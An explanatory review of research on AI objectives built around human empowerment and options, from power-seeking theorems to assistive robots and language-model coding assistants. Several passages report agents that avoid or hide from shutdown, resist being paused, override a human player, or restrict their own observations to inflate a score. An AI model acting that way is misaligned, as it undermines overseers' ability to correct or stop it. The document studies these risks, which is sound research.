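# AI objectives that preserve human options instead of the agent's own

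## What are options, and why point an AI agent at human ones?

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to score well on an objective its designers have set. Designers rarely write down everything they care about, and an agent with an incomplete objective can do irreversible damage. One remedy is to add a general incentive to keep options open, alongside the agent's main task. Options are the different future outcomes that someone could bring about from their current situation. Much of the theory concerns the agent's own options. A smaller line of work instead rewards the agent for what the people around it are able to do, or penalizes it for reducing their options.

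A person is in a room with a locked door, and a robot in the corridor can unlock it. The *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means where the person and the robot are and whether the door is locked. *Actions* are the moves available. The person can take a step or stay put, and the robot can roll, wait or turn the lock. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "if the door is locked and someone is standing at it, unlock it". A *reward* function assigns a number to each state, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. The *time horizon* is the number of future steps that count. Many models instead use a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward t steps away by γ to the power t. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The closer γ is to 1, the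 more weight the agent gives to later rewards.

When the robot unlocks the door, the person can go beyond the room as well as stay in it. Their options have grown even if they spend the whole afternoon in the same chair.

### Why one motive gives both caution and power-seeking

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) shows that some of an agent's behavior is predictable even when nobody knows which reward function it maximizes. In one example, an agent at a junction can enter a shutdown state and stay there forever, go left into a room with two spots where it can stay on only one, or go right into a room with two spots where it can stay on either. Suppose each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1. The shutdown state's reward averages 1/2. In the right-hand room, the agent settles on the better of the two spots, which averages 2/3. The left-hand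 room averages about 0.58 for a patient agent, because when the agent can't stay on the spot with the higher reward, it can visit that spot only every other step.

The ranking does not depend on those even odds. If going left is better under some reward function, swapping the rewards of matching spots across the two rooms produces a reward function under which going right is better. So among all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards over the states, at least as many favor right as favor left, which is the exact sense in which "most" goals favor keeping options open. The spare resting place can only shift the count further toward right.

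A robot that crosses a room with a vase in it can break the vase or go around it. Breaking it removes every future that contains an intact vase, so Turner and colleagues expect optimal policies to be cautious and avoid breaking it straight away. But the same reasoning applies to shutdown, a state with only one future. For most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run will avoid being shut down. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but discarding its scoring. If a ghost catches the player, only one frozen final screen remains, while a living player can still reach thousands of different long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, including ones that look nothing like the original score. *Instrumental convergence* is the general claim that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate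 steps. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the junction example as an argument that superintelligent agents will tend to avoid shutdown.

The two behaviors are hard to separate, even for designers who want only the caution. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) consider a factory robot whose designers may have given it the wrong goal. Spilled paint or a broken machine would hinder many goals, probably including the right one. A robot that preserves its ability to pursue a set of arbitrary goals will therefore tend to avoid such accidents, even without knowing the right goal. But if the robot predicts that someone is about to switch it off, hiding raises its ability to pursue those goals. Penalizing only losses of that ability would not discourage hiding, so they penalize gains as well.

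The theorems behind the general argument cover optimal policies in finite environments, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Counting all rearrangements of rewards equally is also a modeling choice, and it does not reflect how designers pick goals. Seeking power is also not always optimal. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3 on their scale) but is optimal with a probability of only one third. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that behavior that looks like power-seeking can be optimal for an agent that places no value on power itself, but that the results do not establish that deployed systems must behave that way. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects to the informal version of the argument. It argues that survival may help with some goal without helping with the whole set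 of goals an agent finally has, and that getting from there to a catastrophe takes substantial further assumptions.

These objections concern agents whose goals nobody has specified. They offer little reassurance about an agent deliberately built to keep its own options open, because shutdown counts as a loss under the objective it was given. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, list this as a feature. On their measure, an agent with no influence left is equivalent to a dead one, so an agent that maximizes its influence has a built-in aversion to death.

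The proposal is to count people's options instead of the agent's. A broken vase is lost to the person in the room as much as to the robot, so a robot with this objective should still be careful. Its own survival would matter only so far as people's options depend on it. Early evidence from computer games is somewhat encouraging. Turner and colleagues note that an artificial character that minimizes a human player's influence becomes an adversary, while one that maximizes it becomes a helper. More recently, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build a whole objective for AI systems around human power.

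An agent's influence may compete with human options. A robot that holds every key in the building can do more for a person than a robot with one key, but it can also lock every door. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) suggests that agents designed to preserve human options might be safer than reward maximizers, but lists occasional refusal to let people pause them as a possible side effect.

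### Two ways to measure options

None of this can go into a machine until "options" becomes a number. The oldest candidate dates from 2005, when Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, were looking for a utility function that would suit any creature or robot without redesign. A bacterium does well where sugar is plentiful, a chimpanzee when its rank is high, a person with money in the bank. In the board game Othello, players who keep more legal moves available tend to do better. What these cases share, they argued, is room to act. They called their measure of it *empowerment*, and it is the most information, in bits, that someone's choice of actions can carry into the later state of the world:

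$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s), \qquad I(A;S'\mid s)=H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)$$

Here *s* is the present state, *A* is the sequence of actions up to the time horizon, and *S′* is the state at the end, as the person perceives it. *H* is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The difference between the two entropies, called mutual information, is how much knowing the person's actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is taken over every possible probability distribution of actions, *p(a)*. Communication engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a telephone line, the most information it can carry. Here the channel runs from a person's actions, through the world, to what that person later perceives.

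Suppose the locked room has four places to stand, all within reach before the horizon, and every step works reliably. The person's best spread of actions lands on each place with probability 1/4. Uncertainty about the end point is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and knowing the actions removes all of it, so empowerment is 2 bits. If the robot opens the door, twelve places in the corridor also come within reach, and empowerment rises to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Salge and colleagues derive the general rule that when each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach. Because it is a logarithm, each further option adds less than the one before. A fifth place would add about a third of a bit with the door locked, while a seventeenth would add less than a tenth of a bit with it open.

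Empowerment is lower when outcomes depend on chance. If a moving floor carried the person to one of the sixteen places at random, whatever they did, all sixteen outcomes would still occur and empowerment would be zero. Empowerment also depends on how many steps ahead the calculation looks. If it looks one step ahead and the person is ten steps from the door, unlocking it changes nothing. Opening a door raises empowerment only if it adds to the outcomes the person can bring about. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), which built an assistant on this measure, sketches a robot in charge of several doors. One is too small for the person and another leads somewhere they can already go, so opening those two adds nothing.

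The other measure starts from goals. *Attainable utility* is how well someone could achieve a given goal from the present state if they tried. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli identify it with a standard quantity, the optimal value of a reward function *R*:

$$V^*_R(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t)\ \middle|\ s_0=s,\ \pi\right]$$

Attainable utility is the highest expected total of discounted reward that any policy π can achieve. If the person wants to reach a kitchen three steps away through the door, with a single reward of 1 on arrival and γ at 0.9, their attainable utility is 0.9³, or about 0.73, when the door is open and 0 when it is locked. If they want to reach the armchair one step away, it is 0.9 whether the door is open or locked. Attainable utility is defined for a particular goal, so using it as a general measure of options means combining its values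 across many goals, as the power score in the junction example does by averaging.

The two measures can rank the same choices in opposite order. Suppose the robot has time to open only one of two doors. One leads to the twelve-place corridor, and the other leads to a cupboard that has space for one person and contains the person's medicine. Opening the corridor brings empowerment to 4 bits, while opening the cupboard brings it to only about 2.3. But if the goal is to take the medicine, only opening the cupboard helps. Salge and colleagues accept that an agent that maximizes empowerment will not seek out a desired state unless that state happens to offer many options.

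Empowerment also doesn't measure how much a choice matters. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses. Pressing it or not is a single yes-or-no choice, so it counts for at most one bit, even though it makes an enormous difference to every goal that depends on those houses having power. Conversely, an agent has maximal empowerment if a bystander writes down everything it does, because the notes record its actions perfectly, even if nothing else in the world changes.

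The usual definition of empowerment also misses a subtler difference in timing, because it looks only at the final state. In their paper on power-seeking, Turner and colleagues compare two small environments that have equal empowerment at every horizon, but only one lets the agent choose an intermediate stop and a final destination independently. Their preferred measure, averaged attainable utility, reflects this extra freedom, though they concede that empowerment could too if it looked at whole paths. Their measure also has a weakness because it depends on the choice of goals. If the only goal on the list is to be shut down, shutdown counts as the most powerful state.

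Heitzig and Potham consider both families of measures inadequate for an agent meant to protect people. They argue that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of goals, and that attainable utility, as its inventors used it, measures what the agent can do rather than what people can do.

### From the agent's own options to people's

In the 2005 work, other people were just part of the agent's environment. The same research group at the University of Hertfordshire first turned its attention to them in a 2014 workshop contribution, and then at length in Salge and Polani's *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017). Under Isaac Asimov's three laws, which come from a 1942 story, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm; it must obey orders unless they conflict with that; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with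 either duty. Salge and Polani like the spirit of the laws but doubt that a machine could follow them as written, because a robot perceives the world differently from a person and even human lawyers argue over what "harm" is. So they replace the words with three channel capacities, which differ only in whose actions are the input and whose perceptions are the output.

*Human empowerment* measures how much a person's actions can affect what that person later perceives, and the robot acts to raise it. This goal stands in for the duty to protect. In one simulation, a laser blocks the person's way but does not hurt the robot. The robot scores best where its body blocks the beam and lets the person through. It scores badly right beside the person, where it gets in the way, and its position makes no difference when it is far away. Blocking the beam improves the score only when the person is close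 enough to get past it within the time horizon.

A robot with only that aim could wander off whenever it had nothing to contribute. Salge and Polani therefore add *human-to-robot transfer empowerment*, which measures the person's influence over the robot through the channel from the person's actions to the robot's later perceptions. It serves as a loose substitute for obedience. To keep the value high, the robot must stay where the person can affect it and respond to them consistently. The calculation does not depend on which particular response the robot gives. If the robot always moves the way the person moves, the person can learn the pattern and use it as a crude language of gestures.

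*Robot empowerment*, the original quantity from 2005, is the robot's control over what it itself perceives. It gives the robot a drive to preserve itself, but on its own it also makes the robot avoid people, because they are unpredictable and can switch it off. Salge and Polani describe a dungeon game in which a companion character driven by its own empowerment kept out of the player's line of fire, because its model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion.

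The three are hard to combine. If human empowerment strictly came first, the robot would never pursue the other two, since it could nearly always find some tiny improvement in human empowerment. A weighted sum avoids that, but nobody has a principled way to set the weights. The game companion used such a sum. When enemies threatened both it and the player, it saved itself first, let the player take minor damage, and then dealt with the enemies. Salge and Polani think this may well have been in the player's interest. They conjecture that a robot with a long enough horizon would need only human empowerment as its objective, since a wrecked robot can't protect anyone. They offer no proof, and their evidence is a set of small simulations in which the robot already has a model of the person. But if they are right, a robot with only that objective would still preserve itself in order to serve people.

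The same simulations also show the person and the robot competing for control. The robot has a safety mechanism that stops it whenever a person comes within a fixed distance. The person's influence over the robot is highest in a ring around that distance, where one step decides whether the robot halts, and the robot's own empowerment starts to fall in the same ring. Salge and Polani write that control over a shared variable is "a limited resource", so if one party has all of it, the other has none. They measured influence from human to robot partly so that the robot would have no incentive to take control away from the person.

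## How can an assistant raise a person's options without knowing their goals?

Most assistive machines begin by guessing what the person wants, which researchers call *goal inference*. A robot arm on a wheelchair, for example, uses the direction its user pushes the joystick to guess which object they want, then helps them reach it. An assistant that raises a person's options doesn't need to guess, and the case for building one depends largely on how often guesses are wrong.

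Researchers often describe the problem as an *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant work toward the same reward function but only the person knows what it is. The assistant keeps a list of candidate goals and gives each one a probability. Whenever the person takes an action *a* in state *s*, the assistant updates the probability of each goal *g* with Bayes' rule:

$$P(g\mid s,a)\ \propto\ P(a\mid s,g)\,P(g)$$

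Suppose a robot assigns a 50% chance that a person in a room wants the kitchen, which is through the door, and a 50% chance that they want the armchair. In its model, people who want the kitchen step toward the door 80% of the time, and people who want the armchair do so 20% of the time. After the person takes one step toward the door, the robot raises the probability that they want the kitchen to 80%. After a second step, it raises the probability to 94%.

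Du and colleagues point out that the model of how people act may be wrong, and that the right goal may not be on the list of possible goals. If the person wants the light switch beside the door and the robot has never considered light switches, each step they take makes the robot more confident that they want to go to the kitchen. Even a complete list can leave doubt. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot arm moving toward a tissue along a path that also leads toward a cup. The user can't tell which one the robot is aiming for, so they have to keep watching it.

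Even an assistant that correctly guesses a person's goal must still choose how to help. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could clear a path or pick the person up and carry them through. Either way the person reaches the other end, but they walk there themselves only if the robot clears the path. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) warns that fully autonomous assistive devices can leave users feeling disempowered when the machine misreads their goals.

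### Rewarding control instead of guessing

The assistant that Du and colleagues built in 2020 learns by trial and error, guided by a reward with two parts:

$$R(s_a,s_h)=R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h)+c_{\text{emp}}\cdot\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here *s_a* and *s_h* are the states of the assistant and the person. The original reward covers whatever doesn't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. The added term is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and *c_emp* sets its weight. To compute this term, the assistant has to know what moves the person could make, but not what they want.

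Calculating true empowerment requires a search for the best probability distribution over all possible action sequences, and six possible actions over ten steps give about 60 million sequences. Du and colleagues wanted an assistant that could learn while a person was using it, so they replaced empowerment with a stand-in that takes much less computation. A program simulates a few random action sequences from the current state and computes the variance of the end states. High variance counts as high empowerment. They checked this on a simulated pendulum, where the true values are known. Like true empowerment, the stand-in peaks when the pendulum is upright, the position from which it can most easily go anywhere.

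Variance, though, measures how far apart the end states are, not how many there are. If a person can reach either end of a ten-meter corridor but can't stop in between, they have 1 bit of empowerment, and the variance is 25 if the random sequences reach both ends equally often. If they can stop at any of eleven marks a meter apart, they have about 3.5 bits of empowerment, but the variance falls to 10 if the sequences reach each mark equally often.

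Variance also includes outcomes the person doesn't control. The randomly moving floor gives a person no empowerment, yet it scores well on the stand-in. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper raised the case of a wheelchair at a busy road. Jaywalking has the higher variance because it can end in many different ways, while using a pedestrian crossing nearly always ends at the other side. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their stand-in assumes the same amount of noise in every state.

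### Moving blocks for a trapped person

Du and colleagues compared their method with goal inference in a small grid world. A simulated person heads straight for a goal square, but blocks that only the assistant can move are in the way. The assistant sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. In one scenario, two blocks trap the person in a corner; in the other, four blocks surround them in the center. Each condition had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial counted as a failure if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The world was small enough for the program to estimate empowerment directly, by running 1,000 sample trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes.

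| Assistant | Corner: success (mean steps) | Center: success (mean steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Variance stand-in | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
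| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is the better choice when the list of candidate goals is short and correct. Otherwise, empowerment is more reliable but slower. The step counts leave out failed trials, so the 2.27 steps for goal inference with a long list covers only the half of trials that succeeded. The delay is fairest to measure with a short, correct list, because both methods then always succeed. In the center, empowerment takes 4.8 steps and goal inference takes 2.57.

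The failures all have the same cause. An assistant that has inferred the wrong goal moves a block onto the square the person wants. The person walks up to the block and stops, so the assistant learns nothing more about their goal, and both stay there until time runs out. An assistant maximizing the person's empowerment would move the block, because the block takes away one of the person's options. Du and colleagues therefore suggest a hybrid that infers goals when it can and falls back on empowerment when it gets stuck.

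A real person would probably wave or point instead of waiting for 1,000 steps. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study assistance games in which people choose their actions partly to show what they want, and the robot interprets them accordingly. Ordinary inference is limited when two actions are equally good for the task, because the robot can't learn anything from the choice between them. If both sides treat that choice as a signal, the robot can identify the goal in a single step, at least within the class of games they analyze. They tested this on a simple block-building task. The simulated person in the grid world didn't signal their goal to the baseline, so the 50% and 55% figures probably overstate how badly goal inference would do with a cooperative human.

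The grid also suits empowerment. Each trial starts with the person trapped, so almost anything that lets them reach more squares also makes the goal easier to reach. A reviewer raised the same concern about both environments in the paper.

### A copilot for a moon lander

Du and colleagues ran a test with real people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Most people find it extremely difficult. A copilot receives each of the player's commands and can replace it only if it rates the command worse than the best alternative by more than a set margin. The copilot can't see the flags, but it sees the player's last 20 commands. Du and colleagues trained one copilot only on a reward for successful landings, and another on that reward plus a bonus, the variance of the lander's final position over ten random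 rollouts.

The first tests paired the copilots with artificial pilots that had various defects. One pilot chose a wrong action 30% of the time. It landed in 11.6% of games on its own, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the one that had the bonus. A pilot that never fired the main engine landed in 2.8% of games with the ordinary copilot and 10.8% with the bonus. For a pilot that usually repeated its previous action, the bonus made no real difference (38.4% without it, 37.3% with it).

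Twenty people then took part in the user study. After 25 practice games, each played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Their average success rate was 17% with the ordinary copilot (standard deviation 9 points) and 33% with the empowerment copilot (7 points), a statistically significant difference (p < 0.0001). The empowerment copilot tended to slow and steady the craft, although nobody had programmed it to do so, while the ordinary one sometimes took over and swung away from the flags.

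The results are less clear on whether the players had more control. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control of the lander at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. The only difference that remained significant was in ratings of whether the copilot made parts of the task easier. Players' comments suggest that they gained stability but lost some control over the side thrusters.

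The bonus is ambiguous in the same way. The player and copilot steer the same lander, and the random rollouts measure how much room it has to maneuver, regardless of who is steering. When Du and colleagues set the weight of the bonus too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which kept many positions within reach but prevented the player from landing.

This copilot also wasn't really ignorant of the goal. It earned reward for landing and could see the player's recent commands, so it had an incentive and the means to work out where the player was heading. A reviewer called this a combination of goal-free and goal-directed assistance. The study is good evidence that a stability bonus helps people land a simulated spacecraft, but weaker evidence for assistance that makes no attempt to infer goals.

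### Counting the places someone can go

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) reward a helper for how much choice another agent has. They define choice in three ways. *Discrete choice* is the number of different states the other agent can reach in a set number of steps. *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the distribution over those states, so a state the agent almost never reaches adds little. *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the agent's next action, which takes far less computation because it needs no simulation of the future.

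According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), discrete choice is simpler to compute than empowerment because it depends on the other agent's states and not on its actions. In a world without chance, the logarithm of discrete choice equals empowerment. But when chance plays a part, discrete choice can overstate how much control a person has. On the moving floor with sixteen places, it is 16 even though the person has no say in where they end up.

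The tests used several games, and the other agents in them were all artificial. In grid worlds, the helper had to open a door for the other agent or keep out of its way near a dead end. In a foraging game the agents gathered food, and in a version of tag the helper protected another player from pursuers. Helpers were never rewarded based on the other agent's goals, yet they did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and in some cases better. They also made mistakes, such as blocking a corridor that the other agent needed.

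Immediate choice is the entropy of a person's next action, so unlike reachable states, it depends on what they are likely to do and not just on what they could do. Someone who always takes the same route to work has no immediate choice on this definition, however many roads are open.

### Measuring how people actually behave

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, take this shift further. Random rollouts give poor estimates in complicated environments, and they count options that nobody would use. Their alternative is *effective empowerment*, which measures how much a person's actions influence the future given the way that person and the assistant really behave:

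$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\,s^+\mid s_t)\right]$$

π_H and π_R are the policies of the person and the assistant, and *a^H_t* is the person's action at time *t*. The state *s⁺* is a random number of steps in the future, about ten on average when γ is 0.9. *I* is mutual information, which ordinary empowerment also uses, but here it isn't maximized over distributions of actions. The sum gives the assistant a reason to help the person reach states where their later actions will matter too.

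Suppose a person can walk to any of sixteen places, but goes to the kitchen half the time and the armchair the other half. Their empowerment is 4 bits. If we treat the walk as a single choice, their effective empowerment is 1 bit. If they always go to the kitchen, their effective empowerment is zero, because an observer could predict where they end up without knowing their action. Unlocking a door they never use would not change their effective empowerment.

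To estimate this quantity, Myers and colleagues train a neural network to match moments from past play with states that actually followed them. The network learns to do this both with and without the person's action as an input. The difference between the two scores measures how much the action changed the probability of that future. If the person had a 20% chance of reaching the kitchen before stepping toward the door and an 80% chance afterward, the ratio of the two probabilities is 4, so the difference is 2 bits. If the step didn't change the probability, the difference is 0. Averaged over many futures, these differences give the mutual information, up to a constant that doesn't affect which behavior is best. The assistant is then trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, using these differences as its reward.

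This procedure is called *contrastive learning* because the network learns by contrasting the true future with false ones. It requires no list of goals and no explicit model of how people make decisions, but the assistant must see the person's actions, and it learns by trial and error alongside them. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations might raise its score without helping.

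### When does more influence mean more reward?

Influence is useful to people only if it helps them get what they want. Myers and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the two:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H,\pi_R)}\ \le\ \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

*J* is the reward the person obtains, averaged over all the reward functions they might have, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The number *e* is about 2.718. The theorem uses a standard model of imperfect choice in which people are more likely to take better actions, and β measures how strongly they favor them. The inequality holds when γ is close enough to 1, so that the distant future counts almost as much as the near future.

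Effective empowerment therefore sets a floor on average reward. If β is 10 and effective empowerment is 1, average reward is at least 0.27. Quadrupling effective empowerment doubles the floor to 0.54. But the actual reward may already be well above the floor, so an assistant could raise effective empowerment while leaving the person worse off. For a given effective empowerment, the floor is also lower for people who choose more carefully, because their β is larger.

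The proof considers the very distant future. If every state stays within reach, the physical effect of a single step eventually disappears. The step then helps to predict the distant future only because it reveals something about the person's goal, so effective empowerment in this limit can't exceed the information that people's actions carry about their goals. In the model of imperfect choice, people act differently for different goals only to the extent that the choice affects their reward, which links effective empowerment to *J*.

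One of the theorem's two main assumptions is that goals are uniformly distributed, meaning that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely. Real people's goals are not uniform, since people are far more likely to want lunch than to want an armchair moved two centimeters to the left. Myers and colleagues say that the argument can work for other distributions with a correction toward states that people are more likely to want. But designers would need to know something about people's goals to make that correction.

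The other assumption is that every state has some chance of being reached. A game that restarts from random positions satisfies this automatically, but ordinary life doesn't, because some changes, such as a broken vase or a patient's death, can't be undone. This gap is the more serious one for safety, because preventing irreversible damage is a main reason to preserve options, and the theorem doesn't cover a world where such damage can happen.

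The guarantee also relies on a simplified model of imperfect choice, although the training method does not. People don't reliably act as such models predict, which was one complaint about goal inference. The experiments also used a γ of 0.9, while the guarantee applies in the limit as γ approaches 1. The theorem is best read as an explanation of why influence and reward should often go together, and the case for using the method in practice depends on its experiments.

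### Cooking with an imitation human

Myers and colleagues first made the block puzzle harder by adding blocks. With two blocks, as in the original benchmark, their method eventually matched the one from Du and colleagues but learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random, while the new one scored much higher.

They then tested their assistant in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together in a shared kitchen. A program trained to imitate recorded human play stood in for the human cook. They compared their assistant with the method from Du and colleagues, an algorithm that infers the partner's reward function from behavior, and an assistant that acted at random.

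| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in all three kitchens. Its lead over the two older methods is less impressive than it looks, because in no kitchen did either one clearly beat an assistant that acted at random. The new method scored about 21% to 40% higher than the random assistant.

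In one episode in the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. It went where its partner's actions made the most difference, whereas an assistant concerned only with output might have finished filling the second pot.

An imitation trained on recorded games stood in for a real person. It has a fixed style of play and doesn't get annoyed, change its mind or try to work out what the assistant is doing. Myers and colleagues list this as a limitation, and also note that raising someone's influence can conflict with a goal that narrows their options, such as having a child. Among these three projects, the main evidence about people working with an assistant in real time still comes from the 20 players of Lunar Lander.

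### Control over the wrong things

The block puzzle and the kitchen contain few things that a person could control but wouldn't care about. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) construct an environment where such things dominate. A person has three steps and one of four possible goals. The robot can make the controls for the goals work, which guarantees that the person gets what they want. Or it can disable those controls and activate a board of seven switches that don't affect any goal.

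On the switchboard, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each of three steps. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment measured over the whole path. With the useful controls, the person can reach any of four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment will choose the switchboard, which leaves every goal out of reach. Adding switches or time widens the gap in empowerment without limit.

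Like the switchboard, most real environments have far more controllable details than any person has goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that people care whether a room is clean, but not where each speck of dust is.

Effective empowerment is less exposed to this problem, depending on how people react to a useless board. The score is zero if they ignore it, because their actions then have no influence, but every flip counts if they fiddle with it. The imperfect chooser in the theorem by Myers and colleagues picks at random when no action offers any gain, and so would fiddle. This is consistent with the theorem only because its uniform spread of goals treats every switch position as something a person might want.

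A different problem is that mutual information can stay the same when controls are rewired. Suppose an interface for two goals delivers the one the person chooses 90% of the time and otherwise fails. The outcome then carries 0.9 bits of information about their choice. If someone swaps the wires, the person gets the wrong goal 90% of the time and never gets the right one, but the outcome still carries 0.9 bits. Shuffling the keys on a keyboard likewise leaves the mutual information between keys and outcomes unchanged. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues hold the person's behavior fixed in this comparison, but real users could often learn the new layout. Until they did, a score based purely on mutual information would give the assistant no reason to fix it.

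Neither problem arises in every environment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random one-step environments, each with 50 states, in which every outcome was a possible goal and the controls were not scrambled. For roughly 79% of pairs of states, empowerment agreed with a score based on how reliably people could reach their goals. This makes empowerment a decent rule of thumb, but these environments excluded both known problems.

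### Shared control since then

In *shared autonomy*, a person and a machine steer together, as in Lunar Lander. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) is the most direct successor to effective empowerment, but it applies the idea to training language models rather than to shared autonomy. Researchers working on assistive robots have largely continued to infer goals, and they now have better ways to address the failures that Du and colleagues identified in 2020.

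One problem is that the list of candidate goals is fixed. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) has a robot arm select a set of plausible goals for the current situation, infer the person's intent from that set, and revise the set as the situation changes. The choice of candidates is still critical, but the robot can revise a bad list during the task. The person can also override the robot's help with their own input. Another problem is that the robot can misunderstand the person without their noticing. *Legible Shared Autonomy* addresses this by having the arm move in a way that shows the goal it has inferred, so that the person can correct it early.

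Long lists of possible goals are also less of an obstacle now. Earlier assistance games typically had about ten or fewer possible reward parameters and took place in small grids. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales the approach to a Minecraft-like building game, with an assistant that plans while still uncertain about the goal. The 50% success rate of goal inference with a long list in the 2020 grid world is therefore weak evidence of what current methods can do.

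In *SAPS* (2026), a person's remote-control input steers a large pretrained model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Such a model's output strongly reflects what people usually do with the objects in view. This makes useful help easier to provide, but it also biases the robot toward common goals, and a person with an unusual goal may have to correct for that bias.

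An assistant usually needs a stand-in for the person during training, whether it infers goals or raises options. Du and colleagues trained their copilots with an artificial pilot that kept repeating its actions, and Myers and colleagues used an imitation cook. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) identifies the choice of stand-in as a central difficulty in training copilots. Its own stand-in searches a small set of recordings of human operators for the moments most like the current one and copies what the operators did. The resulting copilot improved fine manipulation on a physical robot. A similar stand-in might make it practical to train an option-raising assistant for physical work. However, effective empowerment would then measure the influence of the recorded operators, and a new user with different habits might benefit less from the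 assistant.

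## Can language-model assistants be trained to widen their users' options?

AI code completion often suggests a long block of code that is mostly right, and the programmer who accepts it then has to find and repair one wrong assumption. In October 2025 a team from Berkeley and Princeton proposed a remedy in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their method, Empower, trains a language model to write only what the programmer would predictably have written anyway, and to stop where a real choice begins. Five of the six team members had developed effective empowerment a year earlier. As in that work, the assistant doesn't infer a goal, but it now learns from finished programs instead of practicing alongside someone.

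### Stopping where the choice begins

A language model handles text in *tokens*, pieces of a few characters each, and gives every possible next token a probability. To make a training example, the team cuts a finished program at a random point and has a language model calculate how likely the actual continuation was. They keep the longest continuation whose negative log-likelihood stays under a threshold η:

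$$i^*=\max\{\,i:\ -\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n})<\eta\,\}$$

Here ℓ₁:ₙ is the text before the cut, the next *i* tokens are the candidate continuation, and π̂ is the model's probability for that continuation. Negative log-likelihood measures surprise in bits, with 0 bits for text that was certain to come next and 1 bit for text that had a 50% chance. The team then trains the assistant to reproduce the chosen stretch and stop.

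In one problem from their user study, a player walks around a grid and must avoid lava. Suppose a programmer has just typed `for _ in`. This table shows how the finished program might continue, with probabilities invented for illustration. Each row groups several tokens.

| Next piece of the program | Probability | Probability of the whole stretch | Total cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range(q):` | 98% | 98% | 0.03 |
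| `command =` | 90% | 88% | 0.18 |
| `read_next_move()` | 97% | 86% | 0.23 |
| `if command == "MOVE":` | 40% | 34% | 1.55 |
| `if d == "U":` | 15% | 5% | 4.28 |

In the simulations, η was 0.32, so the whole stretch must have a probability of at least about 80%. The training example therefore ends after `read_next_move()`, because the next line depends on how the programmer wants to interpret commands, and the assistant leaves that to them. In the study with real people, η was 4, which allows any stretch with a probability above 1 in 16. At that setting, the example would also include the line about `"MOVE"`, so the assistant would learn to write past the first choice and stop at the second.

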